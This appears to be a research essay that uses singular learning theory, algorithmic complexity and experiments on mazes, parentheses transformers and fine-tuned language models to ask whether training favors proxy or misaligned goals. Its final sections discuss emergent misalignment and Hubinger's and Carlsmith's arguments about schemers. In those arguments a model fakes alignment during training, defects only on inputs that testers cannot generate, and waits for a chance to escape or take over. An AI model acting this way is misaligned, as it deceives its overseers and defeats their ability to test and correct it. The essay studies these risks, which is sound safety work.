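The proxy overtakes the aligned goal at about 433,000 samples and falls behind again at about 1.42 million. In the two-region comparison by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, more data always favors the accurate, aligned solution. Here it first favors the proxy, because the aligned class also contains a simple, less accurate network that loses its advantage before A60 can overtake the proxy.

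Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use the same sum to combine disjoint phases, or regions of parameter space, into a total free energy. The phase with the lowest free energy dominates. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* ranks phases by free energy and counts any swap in the ranking as a local phase transition. In the example, A60 overtakes A30 at about 817,000 samples. This is a transition between mechanisms, but the leading goal doesn't change because P40 is ahead of both. Someone who sorts networks by behavior would count two changes of goal and miss this swap within the aligned class.

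### The price of counting

Could many complex implementations together outweigh a simple one? Suppose that the proxy has one implementation with coefficient $\lambda$ and that the aligned goal has $N$ implementations, all with coefficient $\lambda + \Delta\lambda$. At equal loss, the totals are equal when

$$N\,n^{-(\lambda + \Delta\lambda)} = n^{-\lambda}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N = n^{\Delta\lambda}.$$

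At a million samples, it takes 1,000 implementations to offset a deficit of 1/2, a million to offset a deficit of 1, and $10^{60}$ to offset a deficit of 10. In the earlier five-by-five room, the mouse had 65,536 optimal policies. If each had one equally simple implementation, together they would offset a deficit of only about 0.8.

The penalty for a higher $\lambda$ also grows with the amount of data. A fixed architecture gives a fixed number of separate implementations, so counting them can't offset this penalty indefinitely as the data grows. It can still determine the outcome at realistic sample sizes if the difference in $\lambda$ is small or the number of implementations is enormous.

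### Copies that differ only in order

A neural network layer with 1,000 hidden units has $1{,}000!$ orderings, or about $4 \times 10^{2567}$. Reordering the units changes neither the function nor $\lambda$, and the usual priors treat all units alike. If no two units have identical parameters, each ordering is a separate point in parameter space with a neighborhood of equal weight. Counting all of these points instead of just one lowers the free energy of the class by $\log 1{,}000!$, or about 5,900 nats.

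That is much larger than the aligned goal's lead of 138 nats. It cancels if both goals' networks have the same number of distinct copies, but they may not. For example, two of the earlier tanh networks might each have one input and 1,000 hidden units. One uses all its units, while the other uses only 500 and has outgoing weights of zero on the rest.

Swapping two idle units doesn't create a new copy, because the region already includes every setting of their remaining weights. The half-idle network therefore has $1{,}000!/500!$ distinct orderings instead of $1{,}000!$, a disadvantage of about 2,610 nats. Flipping the signs of an idle unit's weights doesn't create a new copy either, which raises the disadvantage to about 2,960 nats.

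But idle units also lower $\lambda$. A working unit in such a network typically adds 3/2, because all three of its weights matter, while an idle unit adds at most 1/2. This lowers the half-idle network's $\lambda$ by about 500, an advantage of 6,900 nats at a million samples. The other network's extra copies cancel more than 40% of that advantage, but the half-idle network is still favored.

The free energy formula puts the number of copies and the prior in a constant term, which doesn't grow with $n$ but can still be large. If an implementation needs 1,000 weights to take values that each have half the prior density of its rival's, its free energy rises by another 693 nats. A rival with a $\lambda$ higher by 10 would then have the lower free energy until $n$ reached about $10^{30}$. The multiplicity $m$ matters much less, since raising it by 1 lowers the free energy by only $\log\log n$,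 or 2.6 nats at a million samples.

Murfet and Troiani note that the constant and slowly growing terms can be comparable in size to the main ones at finite $n$. The example with A30, A60 and P40 gives the right winner only if the remaining terms are similar across the three or smaller than the differences in $\lambda \log n$. This condition needs a separate argument for networks with millions of weights.

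### Why counting programs adds so little

Computer programs behave differently. Let $K(x)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string $x$ and halts on a given universal machine, where no valid program is the beginning of another. If we feed the machine fair coin flips, it runs a particular program of $\ell$ bits with probability $2^{-\ell}$. Adding up these probabilities for every program that prints $x$ gives $m(x)$, the probability that the machine prints $x$.

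Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which Banerjee (2026) states in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, relates the two quantities:

$$K(x) = -\log_2 m(x) + O(1).$$

The last term is an error bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The shortest program therefore accounts for at least a fixed fraction of the total probability, however many longer programs print the same string.

This is surprising because the probabilities of the longer programs might seem to add up. In an example from *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), a string has three programs of the minimum length and four that are one bit longer. Together they are five times as probable as one shortest program. The theorem puts a fixed limit on this factor, though we might expect it to keep growing for longer strings. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) says that a string may be probable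 because it has many long descriptions. By the theorem, such a string also has a short one.

If $k$ programs of $\ell$ bits print $x$, some program of about $\ell - \log_2 k$ bits, up to an additive constant, also prints it. For example, 1,024 programs of 100 bits imply one of about 90 bits. To construct the shorter program, we design a second machine that runs all programs in parallel and assigns codewords to their outputs. In an example from the *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, a five-bit program prints 11011, so the string gets a six-bit codeword. When a three-bit program later prints the same string, the string gets a four-bit codeword. The codewords never run out because the probabilities add up to at most 1. The universal machine can imitate the second machine if we put a fixed block of instructions before the codeword.

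A program can describe a network's units in whatever order is convenient, but a point in parameter space always has them in one particular order. Specifying the order of 1,000 different units takes about 8,530 bits, which a network architecture generally can't save. Reordering the units produces separate copies of the network, which don't combine into a simpler one. These copies affect only the constant term, whereas if the weights can move continuously along a valley without changing the output, the valley's volume lowers the learning coefficient $\lambda$, and the network counts as simpler.

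Watanabe notes that information theorists call the free energy of a whole model its Bayesian code length. In those terms, the aligned goal's lead of 138 nats is about 199 bits. Results about program length may not carry over directly to networks, because the coding theorem requires a universal machine, and a fixed architecture may not be able to replace many complex solutions with one simple one.

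### Behavior on infinitely many inputs

The coding theorem is about programs that print one finite string and stop, but if mazes can be any size, a policy has to give a move in infinitely many situations.

We can number the situations and have a program print the moves in order, without ever stopping. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* reports that Peter Gács disproved the constant bound for machines of this kind, but that a slightly weaker bound holds. If random programs print a given list of moves with probability $2^{-100}$, then some program prints it using at most 100 bits, plus a constant and the few bits needed to describe the number 100. This result covers finite lists but extends to any infinite policy with positive probability. The limit on program length stays the same as the list grows, and only finitely many programs are that short, so one of them must print every move.

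The known bounds are much weaker for programs that enumerate a set of numbers, which means printing its members in any order without having to say when the list is complete. In *Kolmogorov complexity of enumerating finite sets*, Vereshchagin writes $I(A)$ for the length of the shortest program that enumerates the set $A$, and $H(A)$ for minus the binary logarithm of the probability that a random program does so. Robert Solovay had proved that

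$$I(A) \le 3H(A) + 2\log H(A) + c$$

for every set, where $c$ is a constant. Vereshchagin reduced the 3 to a 2 for finite sets. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, extended this to infinite sets, apart from logarithmic terms.

A set can't be identified from a partial list, because a program that has printed 1 and 3 might have finished or might later print 5. As Vereshchagin points out, the probability assigned to the set $\{1, 3\}$ can therefore fall as well as rise while the programs run. At most $2^k$ sets can have a probability of at least $2^{-k}$, so $k$ bits would be enough to pick one from a final list. Since the list is never final, the proof keeps on the order of $2^{2k}$ candidate sets and extends them as the programs run, so picking one takes about $2k$ bits.

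If a set has probability $2^{-100}$, this guarantees only a program of about 200 bits, which might contribute only a $2^{-100}$ fraction of that probability. Nobody knows whether the gap is ever that large. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov explain that improving the constant 2 with this method would require a new technique, but that the method's limits don't prove that short programs don't exist.

A maze network gives an output in every maze, so printing moves in order is the closer comparison. For a single policy, then, the other programs add little to the contribution of the shortest one. But a goal can include many policies, and the theorem doesn't limit how many. The sum over the 65,536 optimal policies in the five-by-five room could be much larger than the contribution of the simplest one, so counting can still matter for a goal that allows many policies.

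### Goals that cut across behavior

So far each implementation has belonged to one behavioral class. Classes based on a shared goal component can split a behavioral class or combine members of different ones. For example, consider four mice in mazes small enough for a lookup table. Three appeared earlier. A plans its route to the cheese, C seeks the cheese but looks only three steps ahead, and D plans its route to the corner. The fourth, L, makes the same moves as A but looks them up, without representing a target.

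During training the cheese is always in the corner and every dead end is short, so all four do equally well. In other mazes C sometimes gets stuck. The behavioral class for cheese-seeking contains A and L, while the goal-component class contains A and C. Neither contains the other, so the bounds don't tell us which is more probable. Here are two made-up sets of learning coefficients, again with a million samples:

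| A | L | C | D | Same moves | Same goal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 35 | 50 | 40 | Cheese wins by 69 nats | Corner wins by 69 nats |
| 45 | 60 | 25 | 40 | Corner wins by 69 nats | Cheese wins by 207 nats |

In both rows, the winning goal depends on the definition, but a different definition favors the corner in each. In the top row it is the component rule, which excludes the most probable mouse, L, because L has no goal under that rule. In the bottom row it is the behavioral definition, which excludes the most probable mouse, C, because C doesn't move like either an ideal cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker. One goal can therefore beat another even though neither is probable, so anyone who claims that one wins should also report how much of the posterior belongs to neither.

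Both classes contain A, so each is at least as probable as A. If A had a $\lambda$ of 30, cheese-seeking would be more probable than D under both definitions, whatever the values for L and C. The definitions can rank these two goals differently only when A is not more probable than D, the corner-seekers.

### When one basin holds two goals

A low-loss basin can contain more than one goal. Lubana and colleagues found low-loss paths between networks that rely on different attributes, which casts doubt on treating each basin as one goal. The earlier corridor mouse example shows that even a tiny neighborhood within a basin can contain two goals.

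Recall that this mouse goes right when its score, $f(x) = d + a\tanh(bx+c)$, is positive, and that fitting the training data requires only $f(1) = 1$. Set $b = 1$, $c = 0$, $a = t/\tanh(1)$ and $d = 1-t$. Then

$$f(1) = 1, \qquad f(-1) = 1 - 2t.$$

As $t$ increases from 0 to 1, the training loss stays at zero, but the score with the cheese at the left end falls from 1 to −1. The mouse always goes right when $t$ is below 1/2 and follows the cheese when $t$ is above 1/2. Any ball around the point $t = 1/2$, however small, contains both kinds of mouse.

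$\lambda$ is 1/2 for every network that fits this training data, so it can't be used to favor one goal over the other. The boundary between the goals cuts a small ball roughly in half, so the odds within the ball stay close to even. An estimate of $\lambda$ at $t = 1/2$ would accurately describe the basin but not a particular goal.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues attribute differences in how equally good networks generalize to differences in their internal algorithms. Whether this holds here depends on how finely we describe an algorithm. The mice at $t = 0.49$ and $t = 0.51$ both add a fixed rightward pull to a signal from the cheese, and only the relative strengths differ. A description that leaves out those strengths gives both mice the same algorithm, even though they go to opposite ends when the cheese is on the left.

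We can still use the rule for combining regions if we first divide each basin by goal and then add up the pieces that share a goal. We can't use the training loss to find the dividing line, since it is zero on both sides. The line may also be hard to draw in practice. Wang and Murfet measured the accuracy of parentheses networks on a kind of string left out of training, and it ranged from near zero, which indicates one rule, to near one, which indicates the other. A network in the middle of that range follows neither rule consistently. Wang and Murfet did not test whether any networks with different accuracies share a basin.

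## How have experiments drawn the line between goals?

The experiments that come closest to comparing goals sort networks by behavior and then measure the complexity of individual networks in each class. The learning coefficient of a behavioral class is that of its simplest implementation, so these measurements are informative about the class only if training produced that implementation or one of similar complexity.

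### Three phases in an open grid

Elliott and colleagues trained agents in a room of 11 by 11 cells with no inner walls. In the 25 runs they analyzed most closely, they put the cheese in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. The reward for reaching it shrank by 2% with every extra step. There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the researchers could inspect an agent's policy in every one and calculate its regret exactly.

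Most agents passed through three phases, and the estimated LLC rose sharply at each transition:

| Phase | What the agent does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Takes a shortest path to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

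The estimate rises whenever regret falls, but Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the two have a straight-line relationship across the three phases ($p \approx 0.0001$). This is evidence that the estimate is not just another measure of regret.

They define their phases by behavior and state all the choices this requires. The inputs are all 14,520 arrangements. Phase 3 is defined by the set of policies whose every move brings the mouse closer to the cheese, and an agent counts as phase 3 if its distance from this set is less than 15% of the maximum. Because the distance pools all the arrangements, an agent could act completely wrongly in a few percent of them and still count as a cheese-seeker.

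The tolerance mattered little between 8% and 16%, where the time from phase 2 to phase 3 stayed within 25% of its original value. Above 16%, the procedure reported phase 2 too early, and below 5% it found no phases in any run. The list of phases is less secure, because the researchers compiled it from the policies they saw in training. They also found a rare fourth kind of agent, which took the best route only if the cheese was on one side of it. Someone who started with only "corner" and "cheese" would have had to force this agent into one of those classes or leave it out.

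Phase 2 is also hard to classify under the goal-component rule. The agent ends up in the corner, but it must register where the cheese is to choose a path through it, so a component that contained only "corner" would not explain this behavior. The network might represent two targets, or one target and a rule for breaking ties, and the policy alone doesn't show which.

### What one standard deviation is worth

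On average, cheese-seeking had an LLC about 203 higher than corner-seeking. We can put this into the formula for the critical sample size, the point at which the posterior switches from the simpler solution to the more accurate one. Suppose that heading for the corner costs 0.01 in expected reward, and that the coefficient of phase 2 is at its mean:

| Coefficient of phase 3 | Excess over phase 2 | Critical sample size |
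|---|---|---|
| 243.5 (one standard deviation below the mean) | 117.3 | 139,000 |
| 328.7 (the mean) | 202.5 | 252,000 |
| 413.9 (one standard deviation above the mean) | 287.7 | 369,000 |

If the spread reflected different implementations of cheese-seeking, the top row would be a better guide than the middle row to how long the proxy lasts, because that depends on the simplest implementation. An experimenter who measured only an average agent would then expect the proxy to last nearly twice as long as it should. With 25 agents, even the simplest one found might not be the simplest that exists.

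But differences between implementations are only one possible source of the spread. The agents also started from different random weights and saw different episodes, and the estimates are noisy. Elliott and colleagues used five sampling runs per estimate instead of the usual four because regret fluctuated more than an ordinary loss does, and they had to tune the sampler to keep it from either improving or ruining the policy.

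The agents in phase 3 may compute different functions. In 12,100 of the 14,520 arrangements, the cheese is in a different row and a different column from the mouse, and two moves are optimal. That gives $2^{12{,}100}$ deterministic optimal policies, or about $10^{3{,}642}$. Some of the spread could come from differences between these policies rather than from different ways of computing the same one.

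The assumed loss of 0.01 in expected reward is also far from the loss in the experiment. It would be accurate if the cheese were placed in a random cell in only about 1.6% of episodes. The actual figure was 60%, and an agent that follows the phase 2 policy misses the cheese whenever it lies below the mouse or to its right, which is the case in 71% of random placements. This works out to a loss of about 0.37, which lowers the critical sample size to about 4,600 episodes. Yet the run that Elliott and colleagues illustrate was still in phase 2 after 2,000 gradient steps. Unless each step used only one or two episodes, the agent took longer to leave phase 2 than the formula implies. This is a good reason to trust the order of the phases more than any prediction of their timing.

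The settings also determined whether the proxy appeared. When the researchers reduced the discount per step from 2% to 1%, still placing the cheese in a random cell in 60% of episodes, the agents went straight from phase 1 to phase 3. This can be explained in terms of free energy. With a lower penalty for delay, the shorter routes of phase 2 bring little more reward than the aimless moves of phase 1, so the gain may never outweigh the added complexity.

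### A change that the policy does not show

In every run, the LLC estimate fell during the later part of phase 3 while the policy barely changed. The overall size of the weights kept rising, so shrinking weights did not cause the fall. Under a behavioral definition, the goal stayed the same, since the agent sought the cheese before and after. A mechanistic definition might divide phase 3 into an early, complicated way of seeking the cheese and a later, simpler one.

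The estimate can't settle whether to make that division, because a network can reach a flatter part of the landscape either by changing its algorithm or by keeping the algorithm and letting a few weights become irrelevant. Elliott and colleagues propose estimating the coefficient for one layer at a time to detect internal changes that the policy doesn't show. Swapping internal states in early and late checkpoints would be another way to check whether the algorithm changed.

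They also ran a test closer to the original maze, where both goals earn full reward. They took agents trained on the mixture and re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret. Even so, the estimate often spiked or changed slope when an agent moved between the two phases. The shape of the regret around the weights apparently changed along with what the agent would do in other episodes.

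This comparison matters most for the claim that a proxy is simpler at equal reward. These estimates varied much more than the others, both between runs and within a phase, and they don't show which goal has the lower coefficient. Elliott and colleagues think better sampler settings might help. For now, the gap of 203 comes from episodes on which cheese-seeking earns more, and it can't be assumed to hold for episodes on which the two goals earn the same.

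### Counting brackets or nesting them

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid, using training data that two rules fit equally well. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing as opening parentheses. The nesting rule also requires that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The string "())(" passes the first rule but fails the second. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of training, so every training string satisfied both rules or neither.

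They then tested the networks on 1,000 of the missing strings and recorded the share that each network rejected. A perfect counter scores 0 and a perfect nester scores 1. Most networks clustered around the two rules, but networks in a small third cluster judged the new strings by their first symbol alone, accepting those that began with an opening parenthesis.

These networks can't have used that rule on the training strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong and they classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early in training survived, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All the networks in this cluster had one layer and were trained without weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero. If their explanation is right, a network may follow a different rule outside training from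 the one it follows during training. Classifying these networks by their mechanism on training strings would group them with networks that behave differently on the test strings.

Architecture also affected which rule the networks preferred. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Weight decay increased the preference for counting in one-layer and three-layer networks, but increased the preference for nesting in two-layer networks. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the training settings. This fits the earlier point that an algorithm has a learning coefficient only relative to the architecture that runs it.

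### Different heads, same verdicts

Li and colleagues also examined the networks' attention heads, the units that determine how much each part of the string contributes to the result. Some heads distinguished the positions where more parentheses had closed than opened, which is the information needed to check nesting. Networks with heads that did this on training strings usually applied the nesting rule to the test strings.

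Networks that gave the same verdicts could have different heads. Among the networks with heads of this kind, 81% had heads whose focus depended on the state of the string at its last symbol, 9% had heads that always focused on violations, and 8% had both. When Li and colleagues disabled heads to see what they contributed, they found that some types worked against the nesting rule in networks that followed it. A strict mechanistic definition could therefore divide the networks that followed the nesting rule into several classes.

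The same result complicates attempts to find the goal component by looking for the right information. A head can track nesting, and its presence can predict that the network checks nesting, even though the head pushes against that behavior. This doesn't trouble Li and colleagues, who treat internal structure as a means of predicting behavior and cite Dennett, among others, for that approach. It is a bigger problem for someone who needs to say which part of the network encodes the rule.

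### Changing the odds between two rules

Wang and Murfet took 30 of these networks and tried to make one rule more common by raising the learning coefficient of the other. They used only strings on which both rules agree.

Their procedure was as follows:

1. Estimate, for each of 1,024 training strings, how much giving it more weight would raise the LLC of a given network.
2. Average the results over the three networks with the highest scores on the missing strings, and separately over the three with the lowest.
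3. Find the strings for which the two averages differ most, and work out what they have in common.
4. Generate many more strings of that kind, and put them in the training data in place of ordinary invalid strings.

Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are valid except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra parentheses of one kind, and for most of their length more parentheses have closed than opened. Wang and Murfet expected the almost nested strings to raise the coefficient of nesting and the almost equal strings to raise the coefficient of counting. They checked this on 15 of the original networks and then trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

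| Training data | Change in estimated LLC | Mean score of 100 new networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Rises for nesting networks, hardly changes for counting networks | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | Falls for both, and further for nesting networks | 0.497 |

The almost equal strings were expected to make counting more complex, but they made nesting simpler instead. The new networks still shifted toward nesting, as the theory implies, because only the difference between the coefficients affects the odds. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method may have failed because it assumes very small changes to the data, whereas they had replaced about two thirds of the original invalid strings with the new ones. So the measured coefficients agree with the direction of both shifts, but the method for choosing the data correctly predicted only one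 of the two changes in the coefficients.

The networks trained on the original dataset split into two groups, and if we read the mean score as the share of nesting networks, the odds were about 69 to 31 in favor of counting. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in the learning coefficient gives posterior odds of 200,000 to 1, so odds of 69 to 31 require a difference of less than 0.07 if the constant terms are equal. Unequal constant terms might cancel a larger difference, but it seems more likely that training settled in whichever region it reached, with frequencies that depend on complexity but are much less lopsided than those of a posterior.

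### What "algorithm" meant

Wang and Murfet describe their result as selecting between algorithms, but they identified the algorithms by behavior. They classed three networks as nesting because each rejected about 91% of the missing strings, and three as counting because they rejected 11.1%, 0.1% and none. They didn't check which attention heads the networks used. One of the nesting networks had two layers, while the other five networks had three. The averages therefore mix two architectures and may also mix several mechanisms.

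Whether this matters depends on the result. All 100 networks trained with extra almost nested strings became counters, so however many ways there are to check nesting, none appeared, and dividing the nesting class by mechanism would not have changed the verdict. The shift in the other direction is harder to interpret. More networks adopted nesting, but the scores can't show whether the new data made just one version of it simpler and more common, while the others stayed as rare as before.

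A researcher could use the 270 networks to do the comparison in the opposite order. They would group the nesting networks of one architecture by their heads, confirm by intervention that the groups work differently, and only then estimate $\lambda$ in each group. If the coefficients overlapped, the behavioral class would be good enough for comparing complexity. If one group had a much lower coefficient, that group would determine how nesting compares with counting, and an average over all nesting networks would be misleading. The earlier late-discarding and split-discarding networks were analyzed in this order, but they are linear and small enough to work out by hand.

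### The volume around one network

Researchers can also estimate a volume directly instead of estimating a coefficient. Mingard and colleagues did something like this when they counted how often training produced each set of test answers. Counting works only for behavior that training produces repeatedly, which rules out nearly everything a large network does.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a single trained network, the anchor, and ask how much of parameter space around it behaves similarly. They measure this "local volume" as the probability that the random distribution from which engineers draw starting weights would land in the neighborhood. They define similar behavior in two ways:

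- **Low loss.** A nearby network belongs to the neighborhood if it does the task well enough, whatever its individual answers are.
- **Same outputs.** A nearby network belongs if its output probabilities stay close to the anchor's on average, whether or not the anchor is right. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

In both cases, the behavior must also stay within the limit all along the straight line from the anchor. If Lubana and colleagues are right that networks with no straight low-loss path between them use different mechanisms, this condition brings the neighborhood closer to a single implementation. It also excludes the many copies that differ only in the order of their units. A local volume is therefore much smaller than that of a whole behavioral class.

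A straight zero-loss path between two models does not guarantee that they share a goal, though. Such a path connects the two corridor mice, so they are in the same low-loss neighborhood. They also share a KL neighborhood unless the comparison includes cases where the cheese is at the left end.

### One in ten to the 360 million

Scherlis and Belrose prefer the KL definition and apply it to Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights. They estimate that the probability of drawing a network within 0.01 nats of it is about $10^{-360{,}000{,}000}$. This estimate depends heavily on the 0.01-nat tolerance, because in their measurements the volume grows roughly as the tolerance to the power $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of weights. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 nats would increase the probability by about 15 million orders of magnitude, so volumes are comparable only if they use the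 same tolerance.

The exponent $d/2$ is the value for a regular model, whereas estimates of $\lambda$ from the training loss are usually well below it. Scherlis and Belrose offer two explanations for the gap. Requiring the same outputs as the anchor is stricter than requiring low loss, so it leaves fewer directions in which the weights can move freely. Their random distribution also puts little probability on very large weights, which limits how much a flat direction can contribute. If the first explanation is correct, much of the flatness that lowers $\lambda$ comes from networks that perform equally well but produce different outputs. Requiring the same behavior instead of equal performance would then change the measured complexity as well as the set of networks.

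They also compared an ordinary image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which they trained to do well on the training images and badly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume than the ordinary one, even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, where the two networks' behavior was indistinguishable. As with the small linear networks, networks that behaved the same on a set of inputs differed in complexity on those inputs.

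This result favors the better-behaved network, but it is little evidence about proxy goals. The poisoned network had to learn both the task and where to fail, so it had more to encode, but a proxy such as "go to the corner" is supposed to require less than the intended goal. The poisoned network also had the larger volume for much of training, and fell below the other network only after about 30,000 steps.

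The estimates may be far from the true volumes. The method picks random directions from the anchor and measures how far one can go in each before the behavior changes too much. In a space with millions of dimensions, random directions almost always miss the few in which the neighborhood extends furthest, so the simple version typically gives an estimate that is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve it by sampling flatter directions more often, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the true volumes. If the method underestimates one network's volume by more than another's, the ranking could be wrong.

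### Narrow and general misalignment

The most elaborate case of two solutions that agree in training comes from language models. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, explains that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misaligned across a broad range of topics. This effect, called emergent misalignment, surprised experts. If the data consist of insecure computer code, "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general" both fit them, much as "corner" and "cheese" both fit the original maze. Here too one can ask why training produces the broader solution.

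One possible answer is that the narrow solution is hard to find, or fits the data less well. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule in one fine-tuning task. They found no strong cases in which a model had a similar or lower training loss but behaved better on unrelated questions. Comparing behavior at roughly equal loss is the right comparison, but the search covered only the solutions that those schedules could reach, so it can't show that narrow solutions occupy little of parameter space.

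Zhang and colleagues also found that the model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterward. The outcome of fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on its starting point, which lies in a region that earlier training has already shaped. Comparing volumes under the random distribution used to initialize a new network would leave this out.

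Restricting which weights can change also affects the outcome. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits the number of independent directions in which it can change the network. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports a series of LoRA runs that trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code. As the rank increased, the share of misaligned answers among coherent prose responses fell from 15.8% to 3.1%, and an internal signal associated with a misaligned persona weakened. The model also wrote insecure code more often. The proposed explanation is that a higher rank gives the model enough freedom to build a separate circuit for the narrow skill.

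On this account, low-rank training favors the general solution because the narrow one barely fits into the space that training can explore. The result did not hold for a model with 14 billion weights, so it may be specific to the larger model. The runs also differed in how well the models learned to write insecure code, so training did not necessarily favor the general solution at equal loss. Full fine-tuning behaved like the high-rank runs, so we can't conclude from the low-rank runs that general misalignment is simpler in the full parameter space.

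For this kind of goal, even the behavioral line is hard to draw. Researchers usually have another model judge whether each answer is misaligned, and they count the answers that score beyond some threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Changing either one can therefore reclassify networks near the boundary without changing their weights. The usual score can also fail to distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. To separate them, the paper proposes measuring eight kinds of misaligned behavior individually, alongside capability, coherence and refusals, and comparing each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

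Looking inside the models has not yet drawn a firmer line. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few well-behaved examples initially seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, as if the model had switched back to another solution. Much of that effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

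## What does this do to arguments that training favors misaligned goals?

Researchers could detect the problem in the emergent misalignment experiments by asking the models questions, because the models gave bad answers. The best-known arguments that training favors misaligned goals are about models that show no bad behavior of this kind during training. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, calls a model deceptively aligned if it looks aligned in training because it is trying to, as a means to some other end. He expects training to produce such models by default. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls them schemers and defines them as models that seek high reward in training in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. He estimates that standard methods would produce a schemer about 25% of the time, if the model pursues goals coherently, understands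 its own training and is somewhat more capable than a human.

### Two arguments about motives

Hubinger compares three kinds of model, all of which know exactly what their trainers want and do it throughout training. An internally aligned model wants the same thing for its own sake. A corrigibly aligned model wants to find out what its trainers want and do that. A deceptively aligned model wants something else in the long term, such as gold coins, and behaves well so that training won't modify it. He nicknames them Christ (who wants what God wants), Luther (who follows the Bible), and Pascal (who behaves because he fears punishment).

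He first counts the possible models of each kind. There is essentially one way for a model to have exactly its trainers' goals and there are several ways for it to point to a source that describes them, but a deceptive model can have any goal. He then compares the models' simplicity, by which he means the length of the code needed to write down what their weights compute. He treats a model as a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, and argues that all three kinds need roughly the same world model and optimization procedure, so the difference lies in the objective. An internally aligned model has to contain everything its trainers want, whereas a deceptive one needs only the simplest long-term goal available, which doesn't get more complex when the trainers' wishes do.

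Carlsmith describes a similar counting argument. If trainers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it could do well because it values the coins, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. These goals are quite specific. A schemer could value many things, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as it cares about the distant future and playing along in training is a good way to get what it wants. More schemers than non-schemers therefore perform well, so other things equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

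Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it, because it treats training as equally likely to select any individual model. Training might favor some models over others, just as Bob may eat Mexican food because he likes it better, even in a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. Carlsmith relies more on the hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal.

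### What separates a schemer from an aligned model?

Hubinger and Carlsmith both define their classes by motive. To compare the classes' volumes in parameter space, we have to decide which parameter settings correspond to each motive, and the result of the comparison depends heavily on how we decide.

If we classify models by their behavior on the training inputs, the deceptive model and the aligned one are indistinguishable, as Hubinger says, so they fall in the same region. That leaves nothing to compare, as with the two corridor mice when the cheese is always on the right. Hubinger rightly concludes that the answer must come from the inductive biases of training, but those biases can favor one class over another only if something other than behavior on the training inputs distinguishes the classes.

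He illustrates this with an example from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and testing it off-distribution, with the colors swapped, shows whether it learned color or shape. The equivalent for a schemer is an input on which it would defect, or stop acting aligned and pursue its own goal. If we include all possible inputs, the schemer and the aligned model belong to different behavioral classes if at least one such input exists.

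Testers may be unable to produce an input on which the two models differ. In a comment on his talk, Hubinger explains that a model could defect only on inputs that are easy to recognize but hard to generate. For example, it could wait until someone showed it the prime factors of a very large number. The model could check the factors by multiplying them, while testers might have no feasible way to find them. The behavioral definition would still be correct, since the two models differ on a possible input, but it would be useless as a test.

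It also matters whether a behavioral definition covers all possible inputs or only those the model will ever receive. Carlsmith notes that a schemer waiting for an extremely obvious chance to escape may never get one. If it never does, it acts like an aligned model for as long as it runs. It is still a schemer by Carlsmith's definition, but under a behavioral definition restricted to actual inputs it would count as aligned.

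Defection is not a reliable sign of scheming either. Carlsmith points out that a model that cares only about its reward in the current episode might also try to escape or take over if that would get it the reward. A class of "models that defect on some input" therefore includes models he doesn't count as schemers. It also groups schemers that want paperclips with those that want staples, although their behavior would diverge once their defection succeeded.

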